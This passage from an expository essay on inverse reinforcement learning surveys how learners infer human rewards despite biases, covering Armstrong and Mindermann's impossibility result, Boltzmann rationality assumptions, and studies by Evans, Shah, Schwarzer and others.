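All of this depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the intended pair, making that pair the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Even small differences in program length matter, because each extra bit halves a pair's probability under the standard simplicity prior, so a difference of ten bits gives odds of about 1,000 to 1. The prior could therefore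 favour one sign quite strongly just because of the language chosen.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider variations. Counting the program's running time as well as its length leaves the absurd pairs near the minimum. Limiting only the reward's complexity doesn't exclude the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's doesn't exclude the planner that maximises immediate reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would still allow a combination that uses the first absurd pair in some states and the second in the rest.

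### What a positive β assumes

Fixing β at 1, or any other positive number, leaves only the rational reading in the table. The Boltzmann rule cannot represent the indifferent planner, because β = 0 would give an even split, and a positive β excludes the anti-rational planner. Neither exclusion comes from the driver's trips. Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning makes the same assumption when it treats θ·φ as a reward she seeks. The fitted policy would be identical if her reward were −θ·φ and she avoided reward.

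Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, let the learner infer β. Their method puts a prior on reward functions and, for each reward function, a prior on policies. In practice they use the optimal-value Boltzmann model with a gamma distribution over β, which allows only positive values.

Suppose the motorway is worth either 1 more or 1 less than the coast road, and the driver keeps taking it on 80 per cent of trips. With a gamma prior, the learner becomes almost certain that she prefers the motorway and that β is about 1.39. With a prior that is symmetric around zero, it splits the probability equally between that answer and a preference for the coast road with β = −1.39. The size of β also depends partly on the prior, because only β times the reward affects her choices.

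The algorithm works much like PolicyWalk, except that it draws each proposed reward function and β from the prior. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested it on random decision problems and on mazes in which moves succeeded 70 per cent of the time, averaging over 100 runs. Policies optimal for the inferred rewards did better than the demonstrator, even when she was nearly optimal. They also did better than policies from Ng and Russell's algorithm, Syed and Schapire's method, and PolicyWalk.

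The simulated demonstrators followed the Boltzmann rule with a positive β, so these results show that the method works when its main assumption holds. The comparison with PolicyWalk may also be unfair. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis blame PolicyWalk's restrictive prior, but the acceptance rule they give for it omits the normaliser, and that alone can distort the posterior.

### Choosing from a short list of biases

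A single number for rationality cannot represent temptation or a false belief. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) therefore gives the learner a short list of ways a person might depart from optimal choice. She may be mistaken about which restaurants are open. She may also discount hyperbolically, with or without foreseeing that her preferences will change. The learner computes a joint posterior over her preferences, her beliefs, how strongly she discounts and how noisy her choices are.

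In their main example, a person walks towards a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way, although an identical doughnut shop was nearer to her starting point. An optimal agent would not take this route, whether it wanted a doughnut or a meal at the café, but somebody who did not expect to be tempted might.

A simplified version shows how the learner can infer her preferences from this. Suppose she discounts a reward t steps ahead by 1/(1 + t), the doughnut is worth 1, and the café is worth c. At the start, the doughnut shop is four steps away and the café six, so she sets out for the café only if c/7 > 1/5, or c > 1.4. At the door of the doughnut shop, the café is two steps away, so she goes in only if c/3 < 1, or c < 3. If this model describes her, she values the café between 1.4 and 3 times as much as the doughnut she ate.

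Evans and colleagues also show the learner a person who goes to the doughnut shop twice and takes a long route to the café once, apparently to avoid passing the shop. Their model gives a probability of 59 per cent that she prefers the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the visit to the café as noise.

This fictional person's real preferences are unknown, so Evans and colleagues compared the model with human judgement. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 per cent concluded that she preferred the café, which is close to the model's figure but also to an even split. In another experiment, people wrote their own explanations for a single trip, and the three most common kinds were the three that the model ranked highest. These results suggest that the model interprets behaviour much as people do, but they are not evidence that either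 is correct.

The list narrows the possible explanations here, as requiring a positive β did before. The learner can tell temptation from preference because the designer has specified how temptation affects behaviour. Some behaviour still fits several items on the list. If a noodle shop on the long route is shut, a person who took that route may have been avoiding doughnuts, or may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was shut.

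A more recent paper, *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), takes the biases it considers from research on limited attention. It estimates them in small test problems and in driving, and finds that standard inverse reinforcement learning sometimes fails to capture the behaviour of decision-makers who cannot attend to everything at once.

### Learning the planner from known rewards

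Instead of listing possible planners, a designer can try to learn the planner from data. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) represented the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. To infer a reward, they held the network fixed and adjusted the reward until the output matched the demonstrator's policy.

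They avoided the impossibility result in two ways. In the first, the learner trained the network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then inferred the rewards of 1,000 others. In the second, no rewards were known. The learner started with a network trained to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the rewards together. Both methods assume that the demonstrator plans the same way in every task.

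The tasks were random 14-by-14 grids, and the 12 simulated demonstrators included short-sighted, overconfident and hyperbolically discounting ones. Shah and colleagues planned with each inferred reward and measured how much of the best possible true reward this obtained. They also measured how well the learner predicted the demonstrator's actions after the walls had moved:

| Learner | Reward obtained, all 12 demonstrators | Reward obtained, optimal demonstrator | Actions predicted, optimal demonstrator |
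|---|---|---|---|
| Network assumes optimality | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network assumes the Boltzmann rule | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Network learned from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Network learned from a near-optimal start | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Network learned with neither | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact planning, nothing learned | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

The fifth row shows the impossibility result in practice. Without known rewards or a near-optimal start, the learner predicted actions better than any other learner but recovered almost none of the reward. Selecting a model by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the one with the worst reward estimate.

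Learning the planner was clearly better on average across Shah and colleagues' 12 demonstrators, although they conclude that the loss from replacing an exact planner with a network far outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. Their conclusion holds for the optimal demonstrator, and exact planning also did better for every biased demonstrator who made no random errors. But when the demonstrator's only fault was Boltzmann noise, exact planning obtained 8.7 per cent of the reward, while both learned networks obtained about 91 per cent. The larger obstacle to learning the planner is probably the amount of data required, since few people will ever provide 8,000 complete policies.

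In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) leave out the planner and train a network to infer the reward directly from behaviour. On Shah and colleagues' benchmark, this did at least as well for every demonstrator as their method with known rewards. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the network's output converges to the posterior mean of the reward, which an agent should plan with according to Ramachandran and Amir's theorem.

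It can also learn from behaviour that no Boltzmann model would interpret correctly. In one test, a simulated robot arm reached for the mirror image of its real target. This is close to the anti-rational planner, and the network handled it because the known rewards showed that the behaviour was reversed. In a harder task, the arm had to pick up an object and put it in a target location, but the demonstrations only pointed at the location. A policy trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, where 1 means reaching the goal. Training on the true reward gave 0.90, and three methods that imitate the demonstrator scored zero or less.

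Each of these networks learned from 1,280 tasks, with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states of known reward per task. The score on the harder task fell to 0.02 when training used 80 tasks, 100 labelled states per task, and demonstrations that circled the wrong place. The rewards came from a simulator, so nobody had to label the states by hand. The method also requires people to behave the same way in training and in use.

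### Estimating β

Known rewards are useful even if the learner wants to estimate only a single number, β. Suppose an experimenter makes one road worth 1 more to a driver than another, and she takes it 80 per cent of the time. Her β is then ln 4, or 1.39, which also confirms that it is positive. If she later chooses between two other roads and takes one of them 60 per cent of the time, the learner can infer that it is worth 0.29 more to her than the other. But if she was more attentive than usual during the experiment, and her ordinary β is half as large, the true difference is 0.58.

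A single β may also be too crude. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which concerns language models trained on people's judgements of their answers, describes earlier work in which β depends on the type of feedback (Ghosal and colleagues, 2022) or on the person's expertise (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022). It argues that β should instead depend on the particular response. If many people make the same error on a question, a low β for the whole question also discounts the judgements of those who avoided the error.

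*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature its own β. The robot asks the person for new demonstrations that attend to features she may have neglected. It then uses a high β for those features and a low β for the others, and assumes the same reward underlies both sets of demonstrations. The researchers assign these values rather than infer them, so the extra information comes from the request. If she ignored the request, the robot would rely on the wrong demonstrations.

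### Evidence beyond passive observation

A learner that can change what happens to the demonstrator may be able to detect some biases without knowing any rewards. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results, while the observer sees only her choices.

Suppose a diner chooses between two cafés that are good on 80 and 50 per cent of visits, but she recognises a good meal only half the time. She then has the same experience as an unbiased diner whose cafés are good on 40 and 25 per cent of visits. Biechy and colleagues prove that if both diners start with the same beliefs and choose by the same rule, the probabilities of all their choices are identical, so no amount of watching could tell them apart.

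The observer could then make the chosen option fail. An unbiased person soon gives up on that option, but a person with a strong confirmation bias dismisses the failures, because they contradict what she expects, and keeps choosing it. In simulations, the observer could distinguish the two kinds of person almost perfectly after 16 forced choices, or after 27 rounds if the person chose freely.

However, the simulated bias was extreme. Under that test's settings, the biased person would notice fewer than one in 3,000 failures. With weaker biases, the two kinds of people behaved more alike, and in some cases 600 rounds were not enough to tell them apart. The intervention also cannot identify the diner who misses half of her good meals, because she recognises every bad one. Biechy and colleagues add that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in real use, and that fabricating outcomes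 should be forbidden.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how the demonstrator reaches her decision. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and call because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and call because his confident play suggests he has the better cards. The two rewards are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. If she is human, we would first have to know which processes in her brain represent the cards.

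### Are such assumptions acceptable?

One can reply that people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and that these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and say their result is "no reason for despair". They infer that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation, and hope that a few such assumptions, together with sufficient data, will be enough.

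The reply is convincing for the sign of the reward. Hardly anyone would argue that the driver hates the motorway and takes it because she systematically does what she hates. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, merely starting from a near-optimal planner raised the reward obtained from 2.6 to 86.4 per cent.

But in the cases that matter in practice, the question is seldom whether the sign of the whole reward function should be reversed. Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day and wishes she could stop. A learner that assumes she is nearly optimal infers that she wants to smoke, while one that includes temptation among the possible biases may infer that she doesn't. Both assumptions sound modest and fit her behavior, yet they lead to opposite conclusions. Human judges may not settle the question either, given how evenly they split over the café and the doughnuts.

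Tasks with known rewards make the assumption easier to test, because the designer can hold some of them back and compare the inferred rewards with the known ones. But this checks the assumption only on those tasks, and Shah and colleagues concede that people probably have different biases in different tasks. A driver's mistakes in a paid experiment may be a poor guide to her mistakes on the way to work, where the designer has no known reward to check against.
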